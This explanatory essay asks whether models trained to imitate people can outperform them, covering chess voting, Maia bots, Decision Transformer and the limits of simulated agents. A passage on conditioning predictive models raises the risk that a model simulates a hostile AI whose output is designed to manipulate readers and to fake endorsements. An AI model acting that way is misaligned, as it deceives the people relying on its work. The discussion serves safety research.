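Low temperature raised the average estimated chance of winning from 37.8 to just under 40 per cent. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, and in some it was more than five percentage points. In one example, White has pinned Black's rook to the queen, and Black loses a lot of material unless the rook goes to one particular square. As the temperature falls, the model settles on that move. Across all positions, it played Stockfish's top move 29.6 per cent of the time at low temperature and 22.6 per cent at a temperature of 1.

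This pattern fits the voting explanation. A weak player may play reasonably well for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, choosing the most likely move avoids many blunders and keeps the reasonable moves.

The improvement is limited, because the winning move in a pure vote is always one that many of the players would have made themselves. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find new solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

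### Why ChessFormer 1500 did not improve

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500-rated player with noise added, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't play like a noisy 2000-rated one. If so, stronger players' games would contain less of the variety that voting depends on.

To check this, they sampled a million games from each dataset and took the roughly 3,000 positions in each with more than 100 recorded moves. They calculated the entropy of the moves people chose in each position, then divided it by the logarithm of the number of legal moves. A value of 0 means everyone plays the same move, and 1 means all legal moves are equally common. The average was highest for players rated up to 1000 and lowest for players rated up to 1500.

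This comparison is suggestive, but it covers only three overlapping datasets. The common positions come from openings, the start of the middlegame and endgames, so they leave out most of the middlegame. Entropy also doesn't distinguish helpful from harmful variety. If half the players choose a good move and half fall for a trap, the entropy is the same as when they split evenly between two good moves.

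A simulation gives more direct support. Five simulated experts assigned lists of 100 numbers to ten classes, each using a randomly distorted copy of the correct rule. A simple model trained on 10,000 examples, each labeled by one expert, beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. But the distortions were independent by design, so the simulation can't show whether real chess players' mistakes are independent.

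### How strong are the Maia networks?

The Maia networks are a useful comparison because a different group built them differently. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine networks, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in a single 100-point rating band. The bands range from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Unlike a ChessFormer, a Maia network receives the board position and the last few moves.

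The Maia networks learn by behaviour cloning, but they don't copy human play faithfully, because each network always chooses the move to which it assigns the highest probability for its rating band. This amounts to a temperature of zero. If voting helps, each network should play better than the people it learned from. Anderson and colleagues report that it does, and compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players who average out their individual mistakes. CSSLab's *maia-chess*, the page that distributes the networks, also describes them as stronger than their training ratings.

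Three of the networks play on Lichess as bots, so they have Lichess ratings. Their ratings in May and June 2024 support the claim for the weakest of the three but not for the strongest.

| Network | Band it learned from | Rating in blitz (fast games) | Rating in rapid (slower games) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1100–1199 | 1459 | 1510 | Lichess, Lichess |
| Maia 1500 | 1500–1599 | not found | 1662 | Lichess |
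| Maia 1900 | 1900–1999 | 1644 | not found | Lichess |

Maia 1100 was at least 260 points above the top of its band. Other sources also rate it much higher than the players it was trained on. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives it a blitz rating of 1487, and *ChessArena* (2025) puts it at about 1600. Maia 1500 was only about 60 points above its band, and Maia 1900 was more than 250 points below its band. In April 2026, Lichess showed Maia 1900 at 1686 in blitz, still well below its band.

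These ratings were each read once from public accounts, not measured in a controlled test. People may play differently against a bot. The networks also always play the same move in a given position, so someone who finds a winning line may be able to repeat it, though the bots' prepared openings may make this harder. These problems could lower the ratings, but they would presumably affect all three bots, so they don't readily explain why only the strongest falls below its band.

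A better explanation may be that strong players look ahead and the networks don't. Figures from McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg are consistent with this. The deepest-searching version of Stockfish they tested matched the moves of 1100-rated players about 36 per cent of the time and those of 1900-rated players 41 per cent of the time. It matched Maia 1100 in 42 per cent of positions and Maia 1900 in 46 per cent. The comparison is rough because the sets of positions differ, but both networks seem to find Stockfish's move more often than the people they imitate do.

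If Maia 1900 finds good moves more often than 1900-rated players and still has a lower rating, its other moves are probably worse than theirs. A person who calculates a few moves ahead may notice that a natural-looking move loses a piece. Maia 1900 plays the most natural-looking move without calculating ahead.

The same may be true of ChessFormer 1500, which doesn't search ahead either. It may have failed because the players it was trained on made mistakes that were too similar, because a network of its size and design can't play much above 1500, or both. Training the same network on games by much stronger players would help separate these explanations.

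### When experts know different things

Abreu and colleagues call voting "skill denoising" and add two other ways for a model to surpass its experts, skill selection and skill generalisation. To test all three, they created an imaginary world with about 25,000 people, places and other entities, and about 54,500 facts connecting them. They copied its structure from a real database and used a language model to invent the names, so no network could already know the facts. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs about this world in simple sentences. The researchers trained networks on these paragraphs and asked the networks to complete the facts.

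In the denoising test, each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the others. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, a trained GPT-2 got more than 80 per cent right at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. About 20 experts know any given fact, while the mistakes of the other 80 are spread over many alternatives, so the correct answer is usually the most common one.

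Outside such a simulation, people who know little about a subject often share the same misconception and may outnumber those who know better. Skill selection avoids this problem if experts write more about what they know. It drops the assumption that every expert answers every question equally often.

Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly and 30 per cent of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. Each scores 60 per cent on a test with equal numbers of both. If the lawyer wrote 80 per cent of the legal text and the doctor wrote 80 per cent of the medical text, a perfect imitator scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 per cent, so it beats both of them at a temperature of 1, without a vote. If each had written half of the text on each subject, the imitator would score 60 per cent, as the earlier proof requires.

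For two experts a and b and an imitator that samples at a temperature of 1, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence requires

average over test questions of [r(a) − r(b)] × [g(a) − g(b)] > 0

Here r is an expert's expected reward on a question, and g is the share of the training text on that question that the expert wrote. In the example, both factors are positive for law and both are negative for medicine, so the product is 0.36 in both cases. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better than the doctor at everything and wrote most of the text on everything, the average would still be positive, but the mixture would be worse than the lawyer alone.

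The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and varied each expert's accuracy by topic. Each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts overall. Another setting controlled how strongly the experts favoured topics they knew. At the lowest value tested, an expert was five times as likely to write down a fact from a topic they knew perfectly as one from a topic they knew nothing about.

With enough experts, the trained network was almost perfectly accurate, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to what they knew. But it is unclear from the description of the experiment whether experts who were wrong about a fact all believed the same falsehood. If their false beliefs differed, voting may have contributed to the result.

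### Facts that none of the experts knew

Skill generalisation deals with questions that no single expert can answer. Suppose one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. A model trained on both experts might answer by combining the two facts, much as the models in the hidden-city experiment combined distances from separate documents.

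Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on single facts from all the experts. They also included 80,000 two-step facts like the one in the example, but only where a single expert knew both steps. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly. On two-step questions that needed facts from different experts, it was right 34 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a baseline that used simple statistics about the facts. Its accuracy rose with the number of two-step examples it had seen. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised its accuracy to 37 per cent, but rewording the two-step examples had no effect.

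The researchers explain why a network might learn to combine facts at all by comparing two ways of storing the training data. It can memorise each two-step fact separately, which takes one entry per fact. Or it can store only the single facts and look up two of them in turn, which takes one entry per single fact plus a fixed cost for the procedure. A learner that prefers the simplest solution will combine facts once

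number of two-step examples ≥ number of single facts + cost of combining

The experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and at most about 54,500 single facts, so combining facts was simpler than memorizing the two-step answers unless the procedure for combining took more space than about 25,000 memorized entries. The model still got most of the new questions wrong. The bias toward simple solutions may be weaker in real training than in the argument, or the network may have trouble doing two lookups without writing anything down in between.

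The researchers also trained the model to write the intermediate step before its answer, a simple chain of thought, and accuracy rose to over 60 per cent. This gives some support to the second explanation. To answer the Glimmerhold question, the model first writes "Galadron Abyss" and then names its ruler. Each step is a question that one of the experts could have answered, so the task becomes skill selection. Abreu and colleagues leave open how a model might discover a skill that none of its sources had.

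## Can a prompt call up an agent better than any author in the data?

A prompt can make a model write like the best author in its data, and sometimes like that author at their best. To write better than that, the model would have to learn how writing changes with skill and extend the trend beyond the skill of any author in its data. There is little evidence that models do this reliably.

### Choosing among the authors

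A model predicting the next token usually doesn't know who is writing. Its best prediction is a mixture of what the possible authors would write, which is the earlier formula for an author's hidden state with the author's identity, a, as the hidden part:

P(next token | context) = Σ_a P(a | context) × P(next token | context, a)

The first factor is the weight of each author given the context, and the second is what that author would write next. A prompt that signals skill raises the weights of the better authors.

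Suppose novices write 70 per cent of the answers on a physics forum, students 25 per cent and experts 5 per cent. On a certain kind of question, novices are right 20 per cent of the time, students 60 per cent and experts 95 per cent. Suppose also that an answer opens with correct notation that 1 per cent of novices, 10 per cent of students and 60 per cent of experts would use. Multiplying each group's share of the answers by the percentage who would use the notation, then rescaling the results to total 100 per cent, gives the second row of the table. The third row shows the result after a second, independent clue of the same strength.

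| Context | Weight of novices | Weight of students | Weight of experts | Probability of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clue | 70% | 25% | 5% | 34% |
| One clue | 11% | 40% | 48% | 72% |
| Two clues | 0.3% | 12% | 88% | 90% |

More clues would only shift weight among the authors, which would bring the last figure closer to 95 per cent but never above it, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. This limit applies to each question separately, so a model can still beat every author on a mixed test, as with the lawyer and the doctor. A low temperature can also add the gains from voting.

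A clue also works only if good authors write it more often than bad ones do. "I am a leading expert" is a poor clue because people who aren't experts write it too. If 2 per cent of the forum's experts and 1 per cent of everyone else wrote it, the claim would raise the experts' weight only from 5 to about 10 per cent.

This may help explain why telling a model to act as an expert makes so little difference. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested such prompts on 1,140 questions in six fields, using 38 expert roles. Overall, the differences in quality were small, and the prompts mostly changed the character of the answers. They worked best for questions that called for advice, such as those in medicine and psychology. Other language models judged the answers and may have scored longer or more professional-sounding ones higher, so part of this gain could be a matter of style.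 Role prompts may also make little difference because models trained as helpful assistants already write like a competent author. The test covered only a few models, and weaker ones might respond differently.

### What it would take to go beyond them

To go beyond the best author in the data, a model has to learn how the authors' output varies with skill, instead of treating them as a fixed list. It then has to apply that relationship to a level of skill higher than any in the data.

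Suppose a collection of chess games gives the players' ratings, and nobody in it is rated above 1400. In one type of position, the share of players who find a strong sacrifice doubles every 200 points, from 2 per cent at 1000 to 4 per cent at 1200 and 8 per cent at 1400. If the trend continued, 64 per cent of players rated 2000 would find it. A model that extended the trend would therefore play the sacrifice when given a game between two players labelled 2000, even though almost everyone in the data missed it and a vote among them would not select it.

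But a mistake could produce the same figures. Some traps catch only players who are good enough to notice the bait, so the share who fall for one might double between ratings of 1000 and 1200, double again by 1400, and then drop to zero among masters. A model that extended the doubling to higher ratings would play the losing move most of the time.

The data contain no games with a rating of 2000, so the training loss is the same whatever the model predicts for one. The model might extend the trend, play like a 1400-rated player or produce nonsense, depending on how the network generalises, and it takes an experiment to find out which.

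### Asking for a high score

The most direct experiments come from reinforcement learning. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-style network on recorded attempts at video games and simulated robot tasks. Each step of a record gave the current situation, the action taken and the total score still to come in that attempt. The network learned to predict the action from the other two. At test time, the user enters a desired score in place of the recorded one. After each action, the program lowers the target by any points earned, and the network predicts the next action.

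In one task, an agent passes through three rooms and gets a reward for reaching a door in the third, but only if it picked up a key in the first. The training data was 10,000 attempts by a program that acted at random and succeeded about 3 per cent of the time. A model trained simply to imitate these attempts succeeded 1.6 per cent of the time, compared with 94.6 per cent for the Decision Transformer.

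Janus used the Decision Transformer as the main counterexample to the idea that a simulated process cannot be more capable than its demonstrators, and described it as trained on random behaviour. That description fits the paper's three-room task, but most of the standard benchmarks in the paper used recordings of partly trained agents, and some also included recordings of an expert.

The three-room result also depends on what counts as a demonstrator's ability. The random program did very badly on average, but roughly 300 of its 10,000 attempts would have succeeded. The network far exceeded the program's average and roughly matched its successful attempts. A clone trained only on those attempts did just as well, at 95.1 per cent.

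Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give a formula for what an ideal version of this method learns:

P(action | situation, score) = P(action | situation) × P(score | situation, action) / P(score | situation)

The first term on the right is how often the demonstrators took each action. The fraction raises the probability of actions that more often led to the requested score and lowers the rest. This is the same reweighting as in the physics forum example, except that it selects good attempts instead of good authors. So if a chess record begins by stating that White won, a model will give more weight to moves from White's better games. No target score can raise the probability of an action that nobody ever took, because that probability starts at zero.

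In another small experiment, though, a model did find new routes. Chen and colleagues recorded 1,000 random walks, each ten steps long, on a network of 20 points. The model trained on them generated its own targets, with a strong bias towards short routes, and came close to the shortest possible routes to a goal. In 15.8 per cent of cases, it joined parts of different walks into a route that did not appear in any of them.

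The evidence on asking for more than the best recorded score is weaker. Chen and colleagues report that the model could sometimes extrapolate in this way, for example on the Atari game Seaquest. But its average score on Seaquest was only 2.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100, so this is weak evidence about surpassing skilled players. On another game, Qbert, they set a target about five times the best recorded score, and the model did no better than an ordinary clone. For a simulated running robot whose data contained relatively low scores, a target of half the expert's score worked better than the full score. If the model had learned to extend the relationship between score and behaviour, the higher target should have worked at least as well.

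### Luck, missing examples and stitching

Asking for a good result also selects for luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example that is like a choice between two investments. An investor picks the good one 10 per cent of the time, and it pays off in 90 per cent of cases. Otherwise he picks the bad one, which pays off in 10 per cent of cases. He succeeds 18 per cent of the time, and half of his successes come from the bad investment because he chose it so often. A model asked for success will therefore choose the good investment half the time and succeed 50 per cent of the time. This is much better than the investor, but always choosing the good investment would succeed 90 per cent of the time. The only other target is failure, and asking for that would not help.

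Asking a model for the highest possible score can lower its average score. If one option always gives 99 points and another gives 100 points 1 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise, a model asked for 100 will always choose the second.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far such a model can fall short of its target:

requested score − average score achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

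Here ε is the largest chance, at any step, that an action doesn't have its usual effect, α is the smallest share of recorded attempts from any starting point that reached the requested score, and H is the number of steps, each of which can earn at most one point. If chance plays no part, ε is zero and the model gets the score it was asked for, provided some recorded attempts reached it. Proofs are a promising case because their validity doesn't depend on luck, whereas the success of a forecast partly does. But if no recorded attempt reached the requested score, α is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

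Even scores that are possible may be too rare in the data to learn from. In one example without any randomness, the better first action pays off only if a long series of good actions follows, and the demonstrator almost never carries out the whole series. To learn to prefer that action in a task of H steps, a model would need on the order of 10^(H/2) recorded attempts, or about ten billion for 20 steps.

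Another problem is combining good parts of different attempts, which researchers call trajectory stitching. Suppose some hikers start at a lake and choose at random between two paths, one of which leads to a junction. All those who reach the junction then turn the wrong way. Other hikers start in a village, pass through the same junction and reach a mountain hut. A person who read both sets of records could plan a route from the lake to the hut. But no recorded hiker made that trip, so a model asked for a successful walk from the lake to the hut has no example of which path to take first.

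Older methods based on dynamic programming solve this by working backwards, learning first that the junction is valuable because people can reach the hut from it, and then that the path to the junction is valuable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that score conditioning can't do this in general, even with unlimited data. The random-walk experiment shows that it sometimes can, perhaps because the walks thoroughly covered a small network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still describes stitching as the "central limitation" of Decision Transformers, and covers variants designed to overcome it.

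Results on standard tasks fit this account. Dynamic programming did much better than score conditioning on mazes where the recorded behaviour was erratic and a good route required stitching. Score conditioning did well on data that were already good but not optimal, such as a set of 25 human demonstrations. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that score conditioning is "fundamentally limited by the quality of the best trajectories in the dataset".

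Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether the model needs to see scores. They kept only the top tenth of attempts and trained an ordinary clone on them. The clone beat the Decision Transformer on seven of nine sets of simulated movement data, with an average score of 78.2 against 75.4. The difference is too small, compared with the variation between training runs, to conclude that cloning is better. But the result suggests that the requested score mostly serves to select which attempts the model copies.

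Poor attempts can be useful in training. When Omori and colleagues trained the Decision Transformer on only the best attempts, it did slightly worse than when they trained it on all of them. Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect in the Atari games, where they had little data. On Pong, the Decision Transformer scored 106, while a model trained to imitate only the best tenth of the data scored 2.5. A model can learn how the ball moves from bad players even if it should never copy their play. Similarly, a language model can learn from mediocre authors the grammar and facts that help it simulate better ones.

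### Announcing a solution that nobody has

For an unsolved problem, the data contain no successful attempts for a prompt to select. A prompt that announces a solution is also unlikely to produce one. Suppose the prompt is "Here is a complete proof of", followed by the name of a famous unproved conjecture. Only a valid proof would make that claim true, but a predictive model continues the page as similar pages continue, and pages that open this way almost never contain a valid proof.

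Suppose experts write 90 per cent of the pages that mention the conjecture, cranks 1 per cent and novelists 9 per cent. Suppose also that one expert page in a million opens with this announcement, compared with one crank page in a hundred and one novelist's page in ten thousand, and that an expert who announces a proof has a one in ten chance of being right. Cranks then write 91 per cent of the pages that open this way, novelists 8 per cent and experts less than 1 per cent. The probability that a valid proof follows is about one in 1,200.

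The model will rarely write a valid proof after this prompt, even if it could find one. Sampling at a low temperature makes a valid proof even less likely, because it favours the crank more strongly.

Better prediction can reduce the chance of a true answer. A weak model that hasn't learned who writes such announcements might keep the original weights of 90, 1 and 9 per cent, and so give a valid proof a 9 per cent chance, but it probably couldn't write one. A model able to find the proof will probably also have learned that such announcements nearly always come from cranks. Log loss rewards both kinds of knowledge in training, but what the model has learned about who writes these announcements prevents this prompt from eliciting the proof.

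Adding "The year is 2050" may not help either. In text written before 2050, a page with that date is most likely to be science fiction, a forecast or an example of a prompt. Training a model to answer questions changes which authors it is likely to simulate, but if the training examples show an assistant explaining that open problems are unsolved, the model will probably do the same.

This objection is strong against prompts that announce a result, but weaker against prompts that set up the work. Real mathematicians often write notes in which they try an approach, find an error and try another, so a prompt can begin such notes without including anything improbable. If the model can simulate careful mathematical work well enough, the notes might eventually reach a proof, even if the prompt alone doesn't make a proof likely.

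### Making a real solution the likeliest explanation

Another response is to add evidence until a real solution becomes the best explanation for the text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explores this approach in detail. Its main example is AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and the model wrote that there was no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title, after an alignment research organisation, it wrote the introduction to a report presented as a full solution. This looked like a real attempt but offered only general principles. The researchers say they can't tell whether it was the model's best attempt. The model had also been trained further after learning to predict text.

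A prompt can supply only observations, such as a title or an endorsement, and not the fact that a solution is correct. Hubinger and colleagues suggest combining many observations. For a textbook that claims to solve alignment, these could include copies of the page from several days other than April 1st, detailed technical reviews, reliable news reports and cryptographically signed statements from researchers. They also suggest labelling every training document with its true date and web address, so that a prompt can specify where a page comes from.

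The conjecture shows why some kinds of evidence work better than others. Suppose the page adds that ten named mathematicians have checked the proof. Half of valid proofs might include such a statement, compared with one in a hundred mistaken expert proofs and one in a thousand crank proofs. But a novelist can invent the endorsements, so suppose half of the novels include them too. Now suppose the page also has a label giving the address of a leading journal, and that this kind of label is reliable throughout the training data. Among endorsed proofs, the label appears on half of the valid ones, a tenth of the mistaken expert ones, one in ten thousand of the crank ones and one in a hundred thousand of the fictional ones.

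| Source of the page | Announcement only | With endorsements | With endorsements and journal label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with a valid proof | 0.08% | 1% | 96% |
| Expert who is mistaken | 0.7% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Crank | 91% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Novelist | 8% | 97% | 0.2% |

The endorsements nearly rule out the crank, but they leave the novelist as the most likely author. The label then makes a valid proof the most likely continuation. These figures are invented, and the result depends on the model giving valid proofs some probability from the start. The model must also be able to find the proof, or the prompt will produce only something that looks like a journal article.

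A prompt full of improbable evidence may also be recognizable as a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues note that the most likely explanation for the text might then be that someone is trying to get an answer from a language model, in which case the natural continuation is more of the prompt. They think training could teach a model to treat the conditions described in the prompt as real, but are uncertain whether it would.

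Dates can also limit what a prompt brings out. If a model treats every document as written in the present, it will predict only what people can do now, so a prompt may fail to bring out abilities that no present author has. Hubinger and colleagues asked an earlier version of GPT-3.5 whether extracts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But it was inconsistent, and might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. The researchers tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They suggest training models on documents in date order, so that a model always predicts text later than any it has seen.

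### Who would the author be?

Even if a prompt makes the model assign a high probability to a solution being real, the most likely author may be an AI rather than a person. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, the players would almost certainly have been people, but by 2022 a strong enough game would almost certainly have come from a computer. Similarly, the more impressive the work a prompt calls for, the more likely the model is to predict the output of another AI.

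They saw a hint of this in GPT-3.5. It wrote a bland article under the title "The future of AI", and when they asked who had written it, the model answered "an AI writer". When they asked for the author right after the title, before the article, it gave the name Sophia. The quality of the prose may have changed the prediction, but the model's further training could also have made it more likely to mention AI.

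A prompt could call up a superhuman character by presenting its text as the work of an AI, since an AI author might be more capable than any human in the data. But the output would only be the model's prediction of what such an AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues also worry that the imagined AI might be hostile and that its solution might be designed to manipulate the reader.

Adding more evidence to the prompt doesn't always remove this possibility. Suppose a model assigns a one-in-a-million probability that a hostile AI already exists and would fake exactly the page in the prompt, and a one-in-a-hundred-million probability that people will prove the conjecture this week. A page from this week with a convincing proof is then a hundred times more likely to come from the AI than from people. If the AI could fake any endorsement or label, adding more of them would not lower the probability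 that it wrote the page.

Hubinger and colleagues considered several ways around this, such as asking about worlds in which a disaster has slowed AI research, but found problems with each. They conclude that careful prompts might safely bring out work as good as any conceivable person or group could produce. This could be well beyond any author in the data, since a prompt might describe a large team working for decades. They expect the model to predict an AI's output when asked for anything that no human society could produce. They therefore recommend against asking for more than the model can do, which adds risk without improving the answer. One could instead make the prompts increasingly demanding, measure the results and stop when they no longer improve.

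## Why can a simulated agent do no more than the model that runs it?

A simulated agent can do no more than the model that runs it, because everything the agent does is text that the model generates. If a prompt leads the model to simulate a mathematician who proves a theorem, the model has produced that proof. The same limit applies when the prompt describes the character as an AI far more capable than any human.

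The limit applies to the model together with its prompt, the random sampling of its tokens, the number of tokens it generates and any tools it uses. A character can still do things the network couldn't do in a single forward pass, and it can be far more complex than the rule that generates it.

### Running the character means running the model

Suppose a prompt introduces Vera, a codebreaker, and gives her an encrypted message. In 30 per cent of rollouts, she writes the correct plaintext within 2,000 tokens. Anyone who runs the model from the same prompt for 2,000 tokens then has a 30 per cent chance of getting the plaintext. Computer scientists call this argument a reduction, because it converts any way of getting a character to solve a task into a way of getting the model to solve it, with the same chance of success and the same amount of computing.

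In symbols, let S(c, n) be the probability that a rollout of n tokens from prompt c contains a solution, and let v be Vera's prompt. Then

max over all prompts c of S(c, n) ≥ S(v, n)

The left side is the best the model can do in n tokens with any prompt, and the right side is Vera's success rate. Her success rate is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and another prompt might do better. Janus similarly argued in 2022 that a predictive model can simulate agents of any skill up to the limit of its own power.

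The argument doesn't depend on how the network works inside. The plaintext appears in the rollout whether the network has learned how codebreakers think or decrypts the message by a method no codebreaker would recognise and then writes the result in Vera's voice.

A simulated agent's result has to appear in the rollout, where someone can check it. A model can write that Vera factored a 300-digit number in her head, but this shows only that the model can write such a sentence. If the text gives the two factors, a reader can multiply them to check. If Vera instead guesses the combination of a safe and the next sentence is "The door swung open", the reader has nothing to check, because the model wrote both the guess and the outcome and could have made any combination work.

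### What each part of the system contributes

The prompt can supply a method or even the answer. If Vera's prompt includes the key to the cipher, some of the credit for her success belongs to the person who wrote the prompt. Choosing among prompts can also add information. Suppose someone tries 1,024 prompts, each of which produces random answers to ten yes-or-no questions. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets all ten right. The character in that rollout will look like an expert, but it has only an even chance of answering an eleventh question correctly.

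Random choices contain no knowledge, but they let the model make different attempts. If Vera succeeds in only one rollout in a thousand, 3,000 independent rollouts will include at least one success about 95 per cent of the time. A person or program still has to pick out the successful rollout, and that selector is part of the system. Recognising success is easy with a decrypted message, because a wrong key usually gives gibberish, but much harder with a medical diagnosis.

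Tools can make a simulated character even more capable. Suppose the program sends each chess position in a rollout to Stockfish and copies Stockfish's move back into the context. The character will play far better than the network could alone. The reduction still holds, because the network with Stockfish plays equally well, but the character's play is no evidence that the network understands chess.

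One can test what the network contributes by swapping it for another while keeping the prompt, tools and number of steps the same. If a much weaker network does equally well, the ability probably came from somewhere else.

### Can an agent be more complex than the rule that runs it?

If "simulator" means only the rule that produces each step from the last, an agent can be more complex than its simulator, so the limit on what the agent can do is not a limit on its complexity.

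Rule 110 is a counterexample. It is from the same family as rules 15, 30 and 54, which Finzi and colleagues used in their experiments on rows of cells. A cell containing 1 stays at 1 unless both its neighbours are also 1, and a cell containing 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1. Eight bits specify the rule, one for each possible pattern of three cells. Yet Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row and enough time.

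Conway's Game of Life, which uses a two-dimensional grid, also has very short rules. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. People have built working computers inside it. In principle, either system could run a chess program or a whole language model, along with the characters in its rollouts. The rules would stay the same, and the starting state would contain everything specific to the program.

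Physics works in a similar way. The known laws take up very little space compared with a description of any person who obeys them.

A better version of the claim counts the whole system and uses a precise measure, description length. The description length of a text is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. For a rollout,

description length of rollout ≤ length of model + length of prompt + random bits used + constant

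This is because someone who received the model, the prompt, a record of the random choices and a short program that runs the model could reproduce the rollout exactly. The constant covers the short program, and marking where each part ends takes a few more bits.

The random choices in a rollout can be recorded efficiently in about as many bits as the model's total log loss on that rollout. If the loss averages 2 bits per token, a rollout of 1,000 tokens uses about 2,000 random bits. At a temperature near zero, a rollout uses almost no random bits, so even a very long one has a description length hardly greater than that of the model and prompt together.

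The inequality covers the whole rollout, and part of a text can have a greater description length than the whole. For example, a very short program can count upwards from 1 and eventually output every number, but specifying one number with 1,000 random digits takes about 3,300 bits. Similarly, describing one character in a rollout may require saying where the character appears. In a rollout of a million tokens, 40 bits are enough to give the start and end of any passage, so the extra length makes little difference for language models. It could matter a great deal for a universe, because a short description of the whole might not specify which inhabitant one means.

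### Why description length does not limit skill

A program with a short description length can be extremely skilful. For example, one that plays perfect chess fits on a page, because it only has to try every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then work backwards to find the best first move. But it needs so much computing that choosing a move would take far longer than the age of the universe. A million random digits have a much greater description length but no skill.

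So the inequality doesn't limit how well an agent can play chess or how long it can think. Computation has a separate limit. A network does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with seven billion parameters does about 14 trillion operations in a rollout of 1,000 tokens. No character in the rollout can have done more. If Vera claims to have tested 10²⁰ keys one at a time, she is wrong, although she may have found the right key by a shortcut.

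Description length limits how many unpredictable facts an agent can know. Suppose the prompt is "The following chronology of the French Revolution is by a professor of history", and the rollout gives the correct dates of 100 events. If each event could have fallen on any day within a decade, the dates contain about 1,200 bits of information. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token can hold at most about 16 bits, so a 15-token prompt holds less than 250 bits. Random sampling could supply the right dates only by luck. Nearly all the information must therefore have come from the network's parameters.

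As Janus warned, the comparison with the laws of physics is imperfect. The laws contain none of the dates that a history student knows, while a language model's parameters can hold far more information than its prompt. A million-token context holds at most about 2 megabytes, while seven billion parameters stored at 16 bits each take up 14 gigabytes.

A capable character is therefore much better evidence about a language model than about the cellular automaton Rule 110. A chess program that plays well in Rule 110 got all its knowledge of chess from the starting row. But a ten-word prompt can hold very little of that knowledge, so if a language model plays well after one, without tools, most of the knowledge must have been in the network.

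### Why writing out steps can help

A character can often solve a problem that the network can't solve in one forward pass. For example, suppose a clerk multiplies 4,827 by 369 on paper:

- 4,827 × 9 = 43,443
- 4,827 × 60 = 289,620
- 4,827 × 300 = 1,448,100
- 43,443 + 289,620 + 1,448,100 = 1,781,163

In the first line, the clerk works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6. He then works out 2 × 9 = 18 and adds the carried 6 to get 24. The whole calculation takes 19 small steps, made up of twelve single-digit multiplications and seven column additions. If a model that writes out the clerk's working gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time, it gets the answer right about 91 per cent of the time.

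If the prompt instead ends with "4,827 × 369 =", the model has to start with the leading digits. The last digit is easy to find, because it depends only on 7 × 9, and a rough estimate gives the first digit or two. The middle digits are harder, since they depend on many products and on the carries from the columns to their right. The model has to do the work within its fixed number of layers.

Writing out intermediate steps helps a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, because it lets results from the top layer reach the bottom one. Within a single pass, this can't happen, since each layer works on every position of the text at once, using results from the layer below. Once the model has written a token, that token enters the bottom layer on the next pass. With 100 layers and 1,000 written tokens, the longest chain of dependent operations can be around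 100,000 layers long instead of 100. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry only about 16 bits of the top layer's result, but that is more than enough for a digit and a carry in arithmetic.

### What researchers have proved about a single pass

Computer scientists study the limits of a single pass by comparing the network to a circuit of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits have gates that take a majority vote of any number of inputs.

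*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) studies how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the length of its chain of thought. In the table, n is the input length.

| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most, problems that need an amount of memory proportional to log n |
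| About n | At least, every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do by reading the input once |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of n |

A few extra tokens may add very little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. With about n² steps for an input of length n, a transformer can work out whether a network of one-way streets contains a route between two places, which a transformer that answers immediately probably can't do.

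A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can provably imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. One written token is enough for each step of the machine. The transformer uses attention, its mechanism for looking up earlier parts of the text, to find what the machine last stored at a given place on the tape.

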